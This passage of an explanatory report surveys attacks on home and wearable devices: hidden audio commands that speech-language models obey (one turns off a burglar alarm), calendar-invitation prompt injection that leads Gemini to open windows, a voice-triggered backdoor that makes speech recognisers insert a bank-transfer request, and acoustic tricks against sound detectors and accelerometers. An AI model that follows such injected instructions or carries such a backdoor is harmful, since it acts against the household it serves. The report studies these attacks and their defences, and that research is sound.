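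The researchers paired 200 ordinary requests with malicious ones and mixed each pair into a single recording. They gave the recordings to 11 models connected to simulated tools rather than real devices or bank accounts. Another language model judged whether each model had followed the malicious request, which adds some uncertainty to the results.

On average, the models followed the attacker in 49% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro did so most often, in 69.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite least often, in 27%. But without an attack, Flash-Lite completed only 42% of ordinary requests, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro, so its low rate of following the attacker probably reflects weak understanding more than good security.

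Liu and colleagues suggest models that understand audio better may be easier to attack. Their results support this only in part, because a model can apparently understand its user well without always following an attacker's instructions. Qwen3-Omni-Flash completed 93.5% of ordinary requests, slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro, yet it followed the attacker in only 45% of trials.

The type of disguise affected the results more than the choice of model. The table gives averages over all 11 models and the results after the researchers added their own defence.

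| Disguise | Attacker's command followed | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Speech on an ultrasonic carrier | 81.6% | 34.0% |
| Pulses | 75.5% | 25.1% |
| Foreign language | 72.4% | 29.0% |
| Very high frequencies | 70.6% | 2.3% |
| Dialect | 56.2% | 18.8% |
| Noise-like texture | 49.0% | 6.2% |
| Altered speed | 42.3% | 20.4% |
| Scrambled frequencies | 33.0% | 2.3% |
| Inverted frequencies | 7.6% | 0.7% |
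| Whisper | 5.8% | 0.6% |

The ultrasonic result is hard to interpret. The researchers computed these samples with the same kind of modulation formula as DolphinAttack, and do not report passing them through a microphone, which turns ultrasound back into speech. Speech models also commonly work with 16,000 samples a second, which cannot represent frequencies above 8 kHz. If the models recognised a command in these files, some step the paper does not explain must have moved it into the audible range. The 81.6% may therefore show mainly that models follow commands from a second clear voice.

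### Tests in rooms and on a phone

Liu and colleagues also played attacks through the air. With the loudspeaker half a metre from the device, the average success rate was 69% when it pointed straight at the device and 28% when it was 90 degrees to the side. They seem to have played the user's speech and the attack as one mixture from the same loudspeaker, so both grew weaker together. In a home, the user might be close to the device and the attacker's loudspeaker far away, which would make the attack harder.

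Foreign-language commands worked from furthest away. Three models were each tested once at 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres, and 10 of the 12 attempts succeeded. The attack can therefore work across a living room, but 12 trials are too few to estimate how often it would.

Twenty volunteers from the researchers' laboratory used the Doubao AI Smartphone, whose assistant can operate apps. They asked it to check the weather and plan a route while the team played hidden commands. The phone carried out about 60% of the ultrasonic commands, and few volunteers noticed them. This is better evidence than the 81.6% from the simulated samples, because the ultrasound came from a real ultrasonic loudspeaker and passed through the phone's microphone. Volunteers often noticed the distorted sounds. They also heard the foreign or dialect speech, but usually didn't understand the commands. In one demonstration, a hidden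 command made the phone share its live location and text the link to the attacker.

The example closest to a smart home used only simulated tools. The user asked the model to turn up the living-room air conditioning, while the hidden voice asked it to turn off the burglar alarm. The model turned off the alarm and said so in its reply. A resident who heard the reply could turn the alarm back on, but someone who had left the room would not know. Liu and colleagues did not test smart speakers.

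### Separating the voices

The defence in the table relies on the attacker's command usually coming from a different voice. It works in three steps:

1. A model separates the recording into two tracks, the main voice and whatever remains. If the remaining track is almost silent, the check ends there.
2. Another model turns each voice into a list of numbers and measures how similar the two lists are. The required similarity depends on how loud the second track is, because faint voices are harder to compare.
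3. A speech recogniser transcribes the second track to find out whether it contains meaningful words or only laughter and short interjections.

The system blocks the request only if the second track is loud enough, comes from a different voice and contains meaningful words. It needs no stored sample of the user's voice, so it would also work for guests. It reduced successful attacks more than warnings in the model's prompt did, but about a third of the ultrasonic commands and 29% of the foreign-language ones still worked.

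Its main weakness is that it wrongly blocks or questions more harmless requests when other people are talking, as they often are when someone uses an assistant. The rate was at most 1.5% with background noise from a station, street, bus or park, but it rose to 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a small meeting room with several people talking. A family at dinner or a television drama could cause similar trouble, although the paper gives no figures for homes. An attacker who replayed or cloned the user's own voice could also pass the comparison in the second step.

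### Calendar invitations that open windows

An attacker can also target this kind of assistant without using sound. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) hid instructions in the titles of Google Calendar invitations and used them to open a window, switch on a boiler and turn on lights in an apartment. They used their own accounts and the real Gemini phone app.

The attacker sends the victim an invitation, which Google Calendar adds automatically if the victim's settings allow. Later, the victim asks Gemini about upcoming events. Gemini reads the invitation's title, which contains text that imitates the end of the calendar data and the start of new instructions. The instructions are to wait until the victim says something like "thanks" and then operate the device.

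The delay helped the attack get around a restriction in Gemini. Gemini's main model hands tasks to specialised agents, one for the calendar and another for home devices, and Google had designed it so that the calendar agent could not start the home agent. But the calendar agent's output goes to the main model, which can start either one, and the planted instruction was already part of the conversation when the user said thanks.

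The attacker needs only an email address and an ordinary computer. A former partner or colleague may have an advantage, because a calendar that blocks invitations from strangers may still accept them from known contacts. Nassi and colleagues also used invitations and emails to start a video call that filmed the user, find the user's approximate location and steal email subject lines. They did not measure how often the attacks worked. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis of such attacks, notes that asking about the calendar does not always activate the hidden instruction.

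The researchers told Google about the techniques in February 2025 and waited for it to act before publishing that August. In a statement in the paper, Google said it had added more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and models that detect injected instructions. It said all users had these protections before the researchers published. Google also called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of the attacks working.

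Nassi and colleagues rated the risk from the window attack as critical and estimated that the full set of defences they recommended would reduce it to medium. They did not base this estimate on repeating the attacks against Google's fixes. In June 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* that message notifications on Android phones could also carry hidden instructions to Gemini.

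Text currently looks easier than sound for attacking a home. It works from another country, needs no loudspeaker and does not have to survive echo or background noise. Nassi and colleagues used it to operate real appliances, a result that the studies of AudioHijack and overlapping speech do not report. Sound is more useful to an attacker who cannot put text where the assistant will read it but can get near the home or get the household to play a recording. Both attacks exploit the same weakness, so a model that learned to ignore instructions in calendar entries might also resist some of those in sound. Google's text defences alone might not help, because a text filter may miss an instruction that exists only as audio.

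### Speech models that react to one person's voice

An attacker can also tamper with the model before anyone installs it. In *You Are the Trigger* (October 2026), Krčo, Dodd and colleagues built a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a particular trigger appears. Earlier audio backdoors usually needed the attacker to play or add a trigger sound, but this one uses the victim's normal voice as the trigger.

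The attacker needs access to the model during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a new use. This training has two phases. The model first learns to tell speakers apart while it continues to transcribe, by minimising

transcription loss + 0.3 · speaker-identification loss

It then trains on recordings of the victim with false transcripts, mixed with correctly transcribed recordings of other people. Two minutes of the victim's real speech and 18 minutes generated by a voice-cloning program were enough.

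The researchers trained two open speech recognisers, OpenAI's Whisper-medium and NVIDIA's Parakeet, to replace everything the actor Judi Dench said with a fixed sentence. On new recordings of her, this worked 90% of the time with Whisper and 97% with Parakeet. The attack was also triggered by 1.7% of recordings of other people on Whisper, and by none on Parakeet. It worked less well when trained to target four other actors, with average success on Whisper between 50% and 68%. The tampering also made Whisper less accurate for everyone, raising its share of wrong words on one standard test from 6.7% to 13.2%, which a careful developer might notice.

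In a more dangerous version, Whisper transcribed Dench's words correctly but added a request to transfer $5,000. The request appeared in the transcripts of 93% of her recordings. The researchers gave samples of these transcripts to four language models with access to a simulated bank. Their rates of making the transfer ranged from 48% to 82%. Multiplying the rates for the two steps suggests that 45% to 77% of her recordings would have led to a transfer. The paper's abstract gives different rates, 96.9% for the first step and up to 87.5% for the second.

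Another version added or removed the word "not", which could turn "do not unlock the door" into its opposite. It succeeded in only 35% of suitable recordings.

A voice check does not protect against this backdoor, because the speaker is the authorised user. The transcript looks like a normal request, and the language model that receives it cannot detect that nobody said the last sentence. Comparing the transcript with one from a second, independent recogniser would probably reveal the added sentence.

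Further training on ordinary recordings nearly removed the backdoor from Whisper, leaving it active in at most 2.3% of the victim's recordings. Such training was less effective on Qwen2.5-Omni, an audio language model, where one round reduced the backdoor's average success from 46.5% to 32.5%.

Krčo and colleagues ran their tests on recordings, not household devices. The homes most exposed are probably those with a home-built assistant that uses a modified speech model from an unknown source. An attacker would have to get into the company's training process to put such a backdoor into Alexa or Google's assistant.

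## Detectors of alarms, breaking glass and gunshots

A sound event detector doesn't take commands, so an attacker can only change which sounds it reports. In tests on recordings, researchers have made detectors miss real events and report false ones with considerable precision. But when one team broke real glass near Google's smart speakers, the speakers missed most of it even without an attack.

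### From a spectrogram to a score

The detector first turns sound into a spectrogram, a picture in which time runs from left to right, pitch rises from bottom to top, and brightness shows how much energy the sound has at each time and pitch. A smoke alarm's beeps appear as short horizontal bars, all at the same pitch. The sudden burst of breaking glass appears as a column across many pitches, followed by scattered specks as the pieces land.

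Many detectors process this picture with a convolutional neural network, a design that engineers first used widely for photographs. The network slides small filters over the picture, and each filter responds to a simple pattern such as an edge or a bar. Later layers combine these responses to detect larger patterns, and the last layer produces scores between 0 and 1.

A simple classifier scores a whole clip at once. A full detector scores each type of event separately in every short time frame, so it can report when an event started and stopped, and can recognise speech and breaking glass at the same moment. These invented scores show the idea, although real frames are much shorter than a second:

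| Event | First second | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking glass | 0.03 | **0.91** | **0.62** | 0.08 |
| Speech | **0.88** | **0.84** | **0.79** | **0.90** |
| Smoke alarm | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector reports speech throughout and breaking glass in seconds 2 and 3. Each second's score also depends on the sound before and after it, so changing one second of a recording can alter the scores for neighbouring seconds.

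### Missed events and invented ones

A missed event can delay a rescue or let a burglar in unnoticed. A false alert wastes the time of whoever responds, and people who receive many of them are likely to stop checking. Raising the detection threshold reduces false alerts but causes more missed events, as it does with wake words.

False alerts can easily outnumber real ones because real events are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of breaking windows and raises a false alert on one day in a hundred. If burglars break a window once in ten years, the household will receive about 37 false alerts in that time and probably one real one. An attacker could make this worse by causing several false alerts in the week before a break-in, so that the owner ignores the real one.

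### Ordinary noise as an attack

Dos Santos and Nilizadeh (2021), in *Audio Attacks and Defenses against AED Systems*, studied how burglars might use noise to hide a sound from a detector. They would need only a loudspeaker and would not have to know anything about the detector. Neighbours would hear the noise but might take it for traffic or music.

The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of four sounds, using 1,000 recordings that contained the sound and 1,000 that contained something harmless, such as a fan, a pump or children playing. On 300 new recordings, half of which contained the sound, the classifiers were 99% accurate for breaking glass and gunshots, 96% for barking and 94% for sirens. A single classifier for all four sounds was 93% accurate.

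They then added two types of noise to the recordings of breaking glass and gunshots. One was a mixture of traffic and conversation. The other was white noise, a steady hiss with equal energy at every frequency, which they scaled to the loudest peak in each recording. They tried two defences: adding noisy examples to the training data, and filtering noise from the recordings before classification. The table shows the accuracy of each classifier.

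| Added noise | Glass, no defence | Glass, noisy training | Glass, filtered | Gunshot, no defence | Gunshot, noisy training | Gunshot, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic and talking | 71% | 100% | 74% | 92% | 100% | 94% |
| White noise, 46 dB below the peak | 98% | 100% | 97% | 66% | 99% | 68% |
| White noise, 26 dB below | 93% | 100% | 57% | 59% | 99.7% | 62% |
| White noise, 20 dB below | 81% | 100% | 96% | 58% | 99.7% | 60% |
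| White noise, 6 dB below | 61% | 100% | 98% | 50% | 99.7% | 57% |

Half of the recordings contained no event, so a classifier that never reported anything would still score 50%. With the loudest white noise, the gunshot classifier therefore missed almost every gunshot. With noise 26 dB below the peak, its 59% accuracy means it missed about 82% of them, assuming it still classified nearly all the harmless recordings correctly, as the paper's other figures suggest. The abstract reports nearly 100% success for the attack at this level, but the detailed results approach that only with much louder noise.

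White noise affected gunshot detection far more than glass detection. The way the researchers set the noise level may partly explain this. A gunshot has a very high peak and then fades quickly, so noise that is quiet compared with the peak may still be loud compared with the rest of the recording. Traffic and talking, however, hid breaking glass more than gunshots. Dos Santos and Nilizadeh attribute this mainly to gunshots being louder and more distinctive.

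The perfect scores for traffic and talking may overstate how well training on noisy examples works. The researchers report adding these two noises only to recordings that contained the event, in both training and testing. A classifier could therefore score 100% by learning that traffic noise means breaking glass, and in a real home it would then raise an alert whenever a lorry passed. Training and testing also used the same types of noise, so the results do not show how the classifiers would cope with an unfamiliar type.

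The filter reduces parts of the spectrogram whose energy falls below an estimated noise level. It improved the gunshot classifier by at most 7 percentage points. Its effect on glass detection is unclear, because the paper's text reports a gain of about 1 point, while its results table shows a gain of 37 points with the loudest white noise and a loss of 36 points at a moderate level.

### Real glass and Google's Nest speakers

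Dos Santos and Nilizadeh also tested three commercial devices, two Nest Mini speakers and a Nest Hub display. They broke bottles, cups and plates one or two metres away, sometimes while a loudspeaker played noise, and counted how often the devices detected breaking glass.

| Sound | Detected |
|---|---|
| Recordings of breaking glass, played through a loudspeaker | 0 of 15 |
| Real glass, no added noise | 6 of 18 |
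| Real glass, with background noise | 2 of 18 |
| Real glass, with white noise | 1 of 12 |

The fall from 6 detections to 2 could easily be due to chance. If background noise had no effect, the eight detections among the 36 breakages would be split at least this unevenly about 23% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). Combining both types of noise gives 3 detections out of 30, and a difference at least this large from the first group would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Noise probably makes detection worse, but the experiment is too small to establish this.

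The poor result without added noise is more certain. The devices detected a third of the breakages, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 59%, so even at the top of that range they would miss about two in five. However, the room already measured 60 dB, about as loud as conversation, before the researchers played anything.

Some of the misses may have been correct rejections of tableware, because Google intends the feature for windows and its *Troubleshoot sound detection for speakers and displays* lists a dropped plate or drinking glass among the causes of false alerts. The sounds were recognisable, as the researchers' own glass classifier correctly identified all 75 recordings they gave it from the same experiment. Google may have chosen a high threshold to avoid sending alerts for dropped cups.

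After 15 recordings failed to trigger the devices, the researchers concluded that the devices respond only to real sounds. Alternatively, a small loudspeaker may be unable to reproduce the sharp crack of breaking glass. In either case, an attacker probably can't fake a break-in by playing a sound effect, although 15 plays are too few to be sure.

### Perturbations designed for a particular model

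White noise is random, so it is not tailored to the detector's weaknesses. An attacker who knows a model's parameters can do much better by calculating the perturbation, as in the attacks on speech recognisers.

Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, compared white noise with Carlini and Wagner's adversarial method on five classifiers that sorted clips into 41 types of sound. White noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB changed the label in 21% of cases. Carlini and Wagner's method changed it in 99.5% at 46 dB, with a perturbation about a twentieth as strong. A classifier that handles white noise well may therefore still fail against a much quieter sound designed to fool it.

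At most 10% of the sounds with perturbations calculated for one classifier also fooled another, and for some pairs of classifiers none did. This would hinder an attacker who wants to mislead a commercial detector whose parameters are secret. The perturbations also did not need to be louder to make a classifier mistake a sound for a less similar one, such as a cello for a snare drum rather than a violin.

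Those attacks gave a whole clip any wrong label. A burglar would want to remove the breaking glass from a detector's output and leave the speech and barking in place, because a sudden gap or an implausible event could make someone suspicious. Su, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth*, developed an attack for this purpose. Its Mirage form inserts an event and its Mute form deletes one. Both look for a small perturbation that minimises

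adversarial loss + *α* · preservation loss

The adversarial loss covers the event and moments that the attacker wants to change. The preservation loss covers every other event and moment, and *α* sets how much they count. For each score *p*, both use

−[*y* · ln *p* + (1 − *y*) · ln(1 − *p*)]

where *y* is 1 if the attacker wants the detector to report the event and 0 if not. In the preservation loss, *y* is whatever the detector reported before the attack.

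Suppose a detector scores one moment of audio at 0.90 for breaking glass, 0.80 for speech and 0.05 for a dog, and an attacker wants it to miss only the glass. One perturbation lowers the glass score to 0.20 but also lowers speech to 0.30. Another lowers glass to 0.35 and speech only to 0.78. Neither changes the dog score.

| Perturbation | Adversarial loss | Preservation loss | Total, with *α* = 1 |
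|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.22 | 1.26 | 1.48 |
| Second | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

The first perturbation has the lower adversarial loss, but it also makes the speech disappear. The second has the lower total loss and preserves the speech while bringing the score for breaking glass below a threshold of 0.5.

Su and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 clips, usually changing one event for three seconds. They attacked two models, an older design that won a 2017 competition and a recent, more accurate one. The table compares their attack with Carlini and Wagner's method, and each cell lists the older model's result first.

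| Method | Target frames changed | Other frames changed by mistake | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's | 91% / 99% | 12.2% / 3.6% | 13.0 / 9.3 dB |
| Mirage and Mute | 82% / 92% | 5.2% / 0.7% | 20.2 / 13.6 dB |

The new attack changed slightly less of what it was meant to change, but it did much less damage elsewhere and used a quieter perturbation. The success rates of 82% and 92% are percentages of time frames, not trials. If a smoke alarm sounds for three seconds and the attack deletes 82% of its frames, the remaining half a second might still trigger an alert.

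The paper's headline figures of 94.6% and 99.1% are higher but much less informative. They measure the share of all frames, across all types of event, that ended up as the attacker wanted. The reported numbers imply that only 2% to 3% of these needed to change, so an attack that did nothing would score about 97% or 98%.

Simple defences helped to varying degrees. Reducing the recording's sampling rate, which discards its highest frequencies, cut the attack's success rate from 92% to 51% on the newer model, but only from 82% to 72% on the older one. An attacker who designed the perturbation with this defence in mind might succeed more often.

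Su and colleagues had white-box access and report no over-the-air test. Their method also calculates each perturbation for one particular recording, and a burglar cannot know in advance exactly how a window will sound when it breaks or when the sound will reach the microphone. Deleting the sound as it happens would require a perturbation that works for many different breakages and any timing. Inserting a false event looks easier because the attacker can choose when to play it, but the other sounds in the room would still be unknown.

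### Gunshot detectors in cities

Gunshot detectors provide the largest body of evidence on sound detectors in everyday use. Cities place microphones outdoors, and software estimates where a shot came from and alerts the police. The company behind ShotSpotter, the best-known system, says more than 180 American cities use it (Ramjee and Wong, 2026, *Detroit Is Spending Millions on Gunshot Detection Tech*).

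An audit of ShotSpotter in New York found that, on average, 87% of alerts sent officers to incidents that were not confirmed as shootings. Joseph and Carrion (2024) report that officers spent nearly 430 hours on such alerts in June 2023. Even in the system's best period, only 20% of alerts corresponded to confirmed shootings, according to Smart Cities Dive. The company behind ShotSpotter replied that the audit used the wrong metrics.

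The city's contract may have contributed to this. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* found that ShotSpotter met its targets most of the time, but that those targets measured missed incidents, not how many alerts were confirmed shootings. A company judged this way has good reason to accept many false alerts in order to miss fewer shots.

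In Detroit, Ramjee and Wong's team examined 5,853 alerts up to November 2022. Police recovered a gun after 798 of them (13.6%) and made an arrest after two. The police chief says the system helps solve crimes, but news reports have quoted him giving two different figures for the arrests it led to in 2025, 78 and 256. According to Michigan Public's *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter* (2026), the study also found that residents reported fewer gunshots once the system was in place, while average response times did not measurably change. If people stop reporting gunshots because they rely on the microphones, a shot that the microphones miss may bring no response.

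An unconfirmed gunshot alert isn't necessarily false, because the shooter may leave before the police arrive and officers may find no casing or witness. Critics often describe such alerts as false. The opinion piece *Roanoke Removes Gunshot Detectors Months After Approving Them* (Tuccille, 2026) cites a report of false-positive rates above 80% in major cities and more than 40,000 unproductive deployments in Chicago in under two years. The true share of false alerts is probably lower than the reported rates, but it can't be calculated from police records, which also don't show how the systems would cope with deliberate noise.

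### What home devices listen for in 2026

The main makers of smart speakers offer alarm detection, and all of them warn customers not to depend on it. Google's *Learn about sound detection for speakers & displays* describes a subscription feature, available only with a US address, that sends a notification and an audio clip to the owner's phone. Amazon's version is part of its Alexa Emergency Assist subscription, and alerts are off until the customer enables them. In its *Sound Detection FAQs*, Amazon tells customers to listen to each alert and decide for themselves whether to call for help. Apple's *Get alerts for smoke and carbon monoxide detectors* describes a similar feature for its HomePod speaker.

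| Device | Sounds | Maker's warning |
|---|---|---|
| Google speakers and displays | Smoke and carbon monoxide alarms, breaking glass | Does not replace an alarm system and cannot contact emergency services |
| Amazon Echo speakers and displays | Smoke and carbon monoxide alarms, breaking glass | Does not replace an alarm system or life safety device, and may not detect every alarm |
| Apple HomePod | Smoke and carbon monoxide alarms | Customers should not rely on it in high-risk or emergency situations |

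According to *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, Google's cameras can also recognise gunshots and screaming or crying. But something visible has to start the recording, so a camera facing an empty room may record nothing when a window breaks elsewhere in the house.

Sound detection on Google's speakers stops whenever the speaker is playing something, including music or a weather report, according to Google. An attacker who can get one "play music" command accepted can therefore turn off detection in that room for as long as the music lasts, without any adversarial audio. A family can also turn it off by accident when they listen to the radio on the speaker. Closed doors and clutter around the speaker can make it miss an alarm, while alarm clocks and reversing lorries can cause false alerts.

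Amazon also lets customers choose a sound that starts a routine, so a false label can operate a device without a person checking it. TechRadar's *How to set up and use Alexa sound detection* lists crying babies, barking dogs, beeping appliances, running water, snoring and coughing. Amazon's *Popular Alexa routines* suggests harmless uses, such as a reminder to drink water after a cough and soothing music after a minute of barking. The one-minute requirement also makes a brief false detection less likely to start the music. But a parent who uses a crying-baby routine in place of a baby monitor would depend on the detector much more, and a missed cry would matter more than a false alert.

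### A smoke alarm and a speaker that listens for it

A certified smoke alarm has a sensor that responds to smoke and a siren loud enough to wake people. A smart speaker cannot sense smoke or carbon monoxide. It can only recognise the alarm's siren and send a notification over the home's Wi-Fi, and somebody has to notice that notification. If the alarm's battery is flat, there is no siren for the speaker to recognise. Google's *Nest Protect's automatic Sound Check test* describes a smoke alarm with its own microphone, but the alarm uses it only to check that the siren works.

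Noise that misleads a smart speaker doesn't silence the smoke alarm's siren, so anyone at home who can hear it is still warned. The attack matters most when the house is empty or when the only person inside is deaf and relies on the phone alert. A connected smoke alarm can send that alert without a speaker recognising the siren. Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *Fire Alert smart smoke and CO alarm integrates with Google Home* describes one made by First Alert that senses smoke and carbon monoxide, sets off other linked alarms and notifies the owner's phone.

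## Fitness bands, glasses, earbuds and hearing aids

A loud tone can make a fitness band count steps while it lies on a table. The tone shakes the band's motion sensor, so the attack works even if the band can't recognise sound. Some earbuds and hearing aids may use a neural network to clean up speech before the wearer hears it, so an attacker who manipulates the network's output changes what the wearer hears. Researchers have produced false steps on a real band, but have attacked speech-cleaning networks only with recordings and simulations.

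### How a tone becomes a false movement

The motion sensor in a fitness band is a chip called an accelerometer. When the wrist speeds up, the tiny mass inside lags behind and stretches its springs. The chip measures this displacement electrically and works out

acceleration = stiffness of the springs × displacement ÷ mass

Sound waves also push on the mass, usually far too weakly to matter. But a mass on springs has a natural frequency at which it swings most easily, and a tone near that frequency adds a little to every swing, like someone pushing a child on a swing at the right moments. This effect is called resonance. Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017), in *WALNUT*, found that the natural frequencies of most accelerometers they tested lay within the range of human hearing. They also confirmed that the false movement simply adds to the real one:

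reading = real acceleration + *A* · cos(2π*ft* + *φ*)

Here *f* is the frequency of the tone, *A* is the strength of the false movement and *φ* is its timing.

A vibration of several thousand hertz looks nothing like walking, which produces about two steps a second. It can become similar when the chip samples it, because the chip measures too rarely to follow such fast swings. Its readings then trace a slow wave that does not exist, much as a film can make a fast wheel seem to turn slowly. The frequency of the slow wave is

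alias frequency = |*f* − *k* · *F*ₛ|

where *F*ₛ is the number of measurements per second and *k* is the whole number that makes the result smallest.

Suppose a chip takes 100 measurements a second and the tone is at 3,002 hertz. With *k* = 30, the alias frequency is |3,002 − 3,000| = 2 hertz. Between two measurements the mass completes 30.02 swings, but the chip registers only the extra 0.02. After 50 measurements, or half a second, these fractions add up to one full swing, so a step counter receives two evenly spaced jolts a second. At exactly 3,000 hertz, the alias frequency would be zero and the chip would report a constant acceleration.

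Chips normally have a filter that should remove fast vibrations before sampling. Trippel and colleagues found two faults that defeat it. The first is that the filter in some chips lets part of the vibration through, which allows the aliasing just described. They call an attack that exploits this fault "output biasing".

In other chips, the amplifier in front of the filter can't handle such strong vibrations and cuts off their peaks unevenly. Suppose a vibration jumps between +3 g and −3 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity, and the amplifier cuts off everything above +2 g. The average is then −0.5 g instead of zero. The filter removes the fast jumps but lets the constant average through, so an attacker can change the reading by adjusting the loudness of the tone. Trippel and colleagues call this attack output control.

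### False steps on a Fitbit

Trippel and colleagues tested two samples each of 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers, with a loudspeaker 10 cm away.

| | Output biasing | Output control |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the chip | Filter lets vibration through | Amplifier cuts off peaks |
| Models affected | 15 of 20 (75%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| How long control lasted | 1–2 seconds on digital chips, up to 30 seconds on some others | Indefinitely |

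Only three models, all made for cars, showed neither fault. The two samples of each model behaved identically, so an attacker could buy the same device as the victim and practise on it.

These tests used sound at about 110 dB, roughly as loud as a chainsaw. In open space, a sound that measures 110 dB at 10 cm from the loudspeaker would fall to about 90 dB at one metre. To reach 110 dB at a wrist one metre away, the loudspeaker would have to produce 130 dB at 10 cm. Anyone wearing the band would notice an audible tone that loud.

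The team then played a tone to a Fitbit One, using a similar set-up and a $5 loudspeaker. The paper doesn't give a separate loudness figure for this test. The band registered 2,100 steps in about 40 minutes. The researchers didn't need to shape the tone, because irregular false readings were enough for the step counter. The steps earned 21 points on Higi, a website that rewards exercise, but the researchers didn't claim any rewards.

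A Fitbit spokesperson told SC Media that the attack was "simply a way to game the system" and did not compromise user data. That seems fair for step counts, because the band's owner is the person best placed to hold a loudspeaker beside it for 40 minutes. The owner could also get false steps by tying the band to something that moves.

A device with its own loudspeaker is easier to attack from a distance. Trippel and colleagues played a music file on a Samsung Galaxy S5 and changed the readings of the phone's own accelerometer. This let them control a toy car that an app on the phone steered using those readings. The casing also affected the strength of the attack. The same model of chip gave false readings of up to 2 g in the Galaxy S5, but only 0.4 g in a Galaxy Note 3.

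### Two changes to when the chip measures

Trippel and colleagues proposed two software defences that use the regularity of the tone. The first adds a small random delay before each measurement. The sensor then samples the vibration at random points in its cycle, so the attacker can no longer produce a steady alias. Averaging several measurements cancels most of the false movement.

The second defense takes two measurements half a swing apart and averages them. If the real acceleration is 0.2 g and the tone adds 0.7 g to the first measurement, it subtracts about 0.7 g from the second. The measurements are then 0.9 g and −0.5 g, which average 0.2 g. At 3,000 hertz, half a swing takes a sixth of a millisecond, during which the wrist's real acceleration hardly changes.

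Neither defence stops output control, because the amplifier's error is the same in every measurement. Both also require software that can decide when to measure. The team demonstrated them on two analogue chips connected to a separate converter, but 17 of the 20 models it tested were digital. A firmware update therefore might not be able to add these defences to many existing bands. New chips could have better filters and amplifiers. Stiffer springs would also help by raising the natural frequency further above the filter's range, but they would make the chip less sensitive.

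### Tests since 2017

The sampling rate of real devices drifts, which makes precise control harder. In *KITE*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) recorded the rate on seven volunteers' phones for two weeks and found that it varied within a range of 0.3 hertz around a nominal 50. A small drift matters because the alias formula multiplies it by *k*. In the earlier example, a change from 100 to 100.1 measurements a second would reduce the alias from 2 hertz to 1. *KITE* compensates for drift by estimating the false wave and adjusting the tone's loudness to match.

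Movement causes a similar problem. A 3,000-hertz sound wave is about 11 cm long, so if the wrist moves 6 cm closer to the loudspeaker, the tone reaches it about half a cycle earlier. This would matter little to an attacker who only wants to add irregular steps, but a lot to one who wants to imitate a particular movement. Gao and colleagues could control only single-axis sensors remotely while the target was moving. For moving devices with multi-axis sensors, such as drones, they attached a small sound source to the casing.

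In 2024, *Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector* reported a new test in which one of the 2017 chips, the ADXL345, was still vulnerable. Sound made the chip output vibration readings that resembled a machine fault.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the closest retest on a newer wearable in *Siren Song*. They played 85 dB tones from 5 to 10 cm away to two headsets that place virtual objects in the wearer's surroundings. Microsoft's HoloLens 2 gave clear false readings, while Meta's Quest 3 did not, possibly because of its casing or the position of its sensors.

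A headset also uses cameras to track its position. When sound made the HoloLens's motion readings conflict with its camera data, the headset lost track of where it was and reset its position to the starting point. This happened in more than 90% of trials with a moving headset. The headset did not reset when it was still, although virtual objects sometimes drifted. The attack failed below about half the loudspeaker's maximum volume, but still worked when a rock song partly hid the tone.

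In one demonstration, the reset left a virtual wall stuck in the wearer's view. Someone walking in such glasses could miss a step or an obstacle. However, in the attack that used movement, the HoloLens rode on a remote-controlled toy car and nobody wore it.

Comparing different sensors can also expose false readings. *Gyro-Mag* compares gyroscopes, which measure rotation, with magnetometers, which sense the Earth's magnetic field. Sound between 19 and 30 kHz generally affects gyroscopes, but it did not affect the magnetometers in ten sensor models. The method therefore checks for rotation that appears only in the gyroscope's readings. It would not detect false steps from an accelerometer.

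*Banshee* (2026) described attacks on a new target, the motorised mounts that steady drone cameras. These later studies did not test a current fitness band, so they do not show whether the Fitbit result would still hold.

### Falls, crashes, rewards and medical monitoring

The security writer Schneier (2017), in *Acoustic Attack Against Accelerometers*, considered the weakness minor in a Fitbit but expected it to become critical as devices began to act on their readings automatically. A watch that calls for help after a fall is one such device. WALNUT did not test fall or crash detection, so the consequences for these features are inferred from how the sensors behave.

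A fall detector typically looks for a moment of near-weightlessness, a hard impact and then little movement. To fake this, an attacker would have to produce a short, strong false reading and then stop. The paper's results table lists maximum false readings below 2 g for 15 of the 17 affected chips, although its text reports 5 g for one of them. A hard fall can produce several g, so the false readings from many chips might be too weak to pass for one. If the attack worked and the wearer didn't cancel the alert, the watch would make a needless emergency call.

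A missed fall would be more dangerous, but seems harder to cause. The tone adds to the real movement without erasing it, so the impact would probably still show. An attacker could more plausibly block the alert by adding false movement after the fall, so that the watch registers the wearer as having got up. This would require a very loud sound source close to the injured person's wrist, and someone that close could take the watch off instead.

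Crash detectors respond to larger forces than fall detectors do, and makers can program them to check those forces against other evidence, such as a sudden drop in the car's speed. A false crash should therefore be harder to trigger than a false fall if the device requires that evidence.

Trippel and colleagues showed only that false steps can earn reward points. If an insurer lowers premiums based on step counts alone, however, a wearer could use the same attack to pay less at the insurer's expense.

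False readings could also mislead a doctor who judges a patient's recovery from daily activity. Trippel and colleagues list medical uses for four of the vulnerable chips, including pacemakers and nerve stimulators for one and hearing aids for another. They tested the chips on a table, not inside those devices, and airborne sound passes poorly into the body. SC Media also wrote that the attacks could alter insulin pump doses, but the WALNUT paper reports no such test. It mentions earlier work in which attackers used infrared light on infusion pumps.

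### Voice assistants in earbuds, watches and glasses

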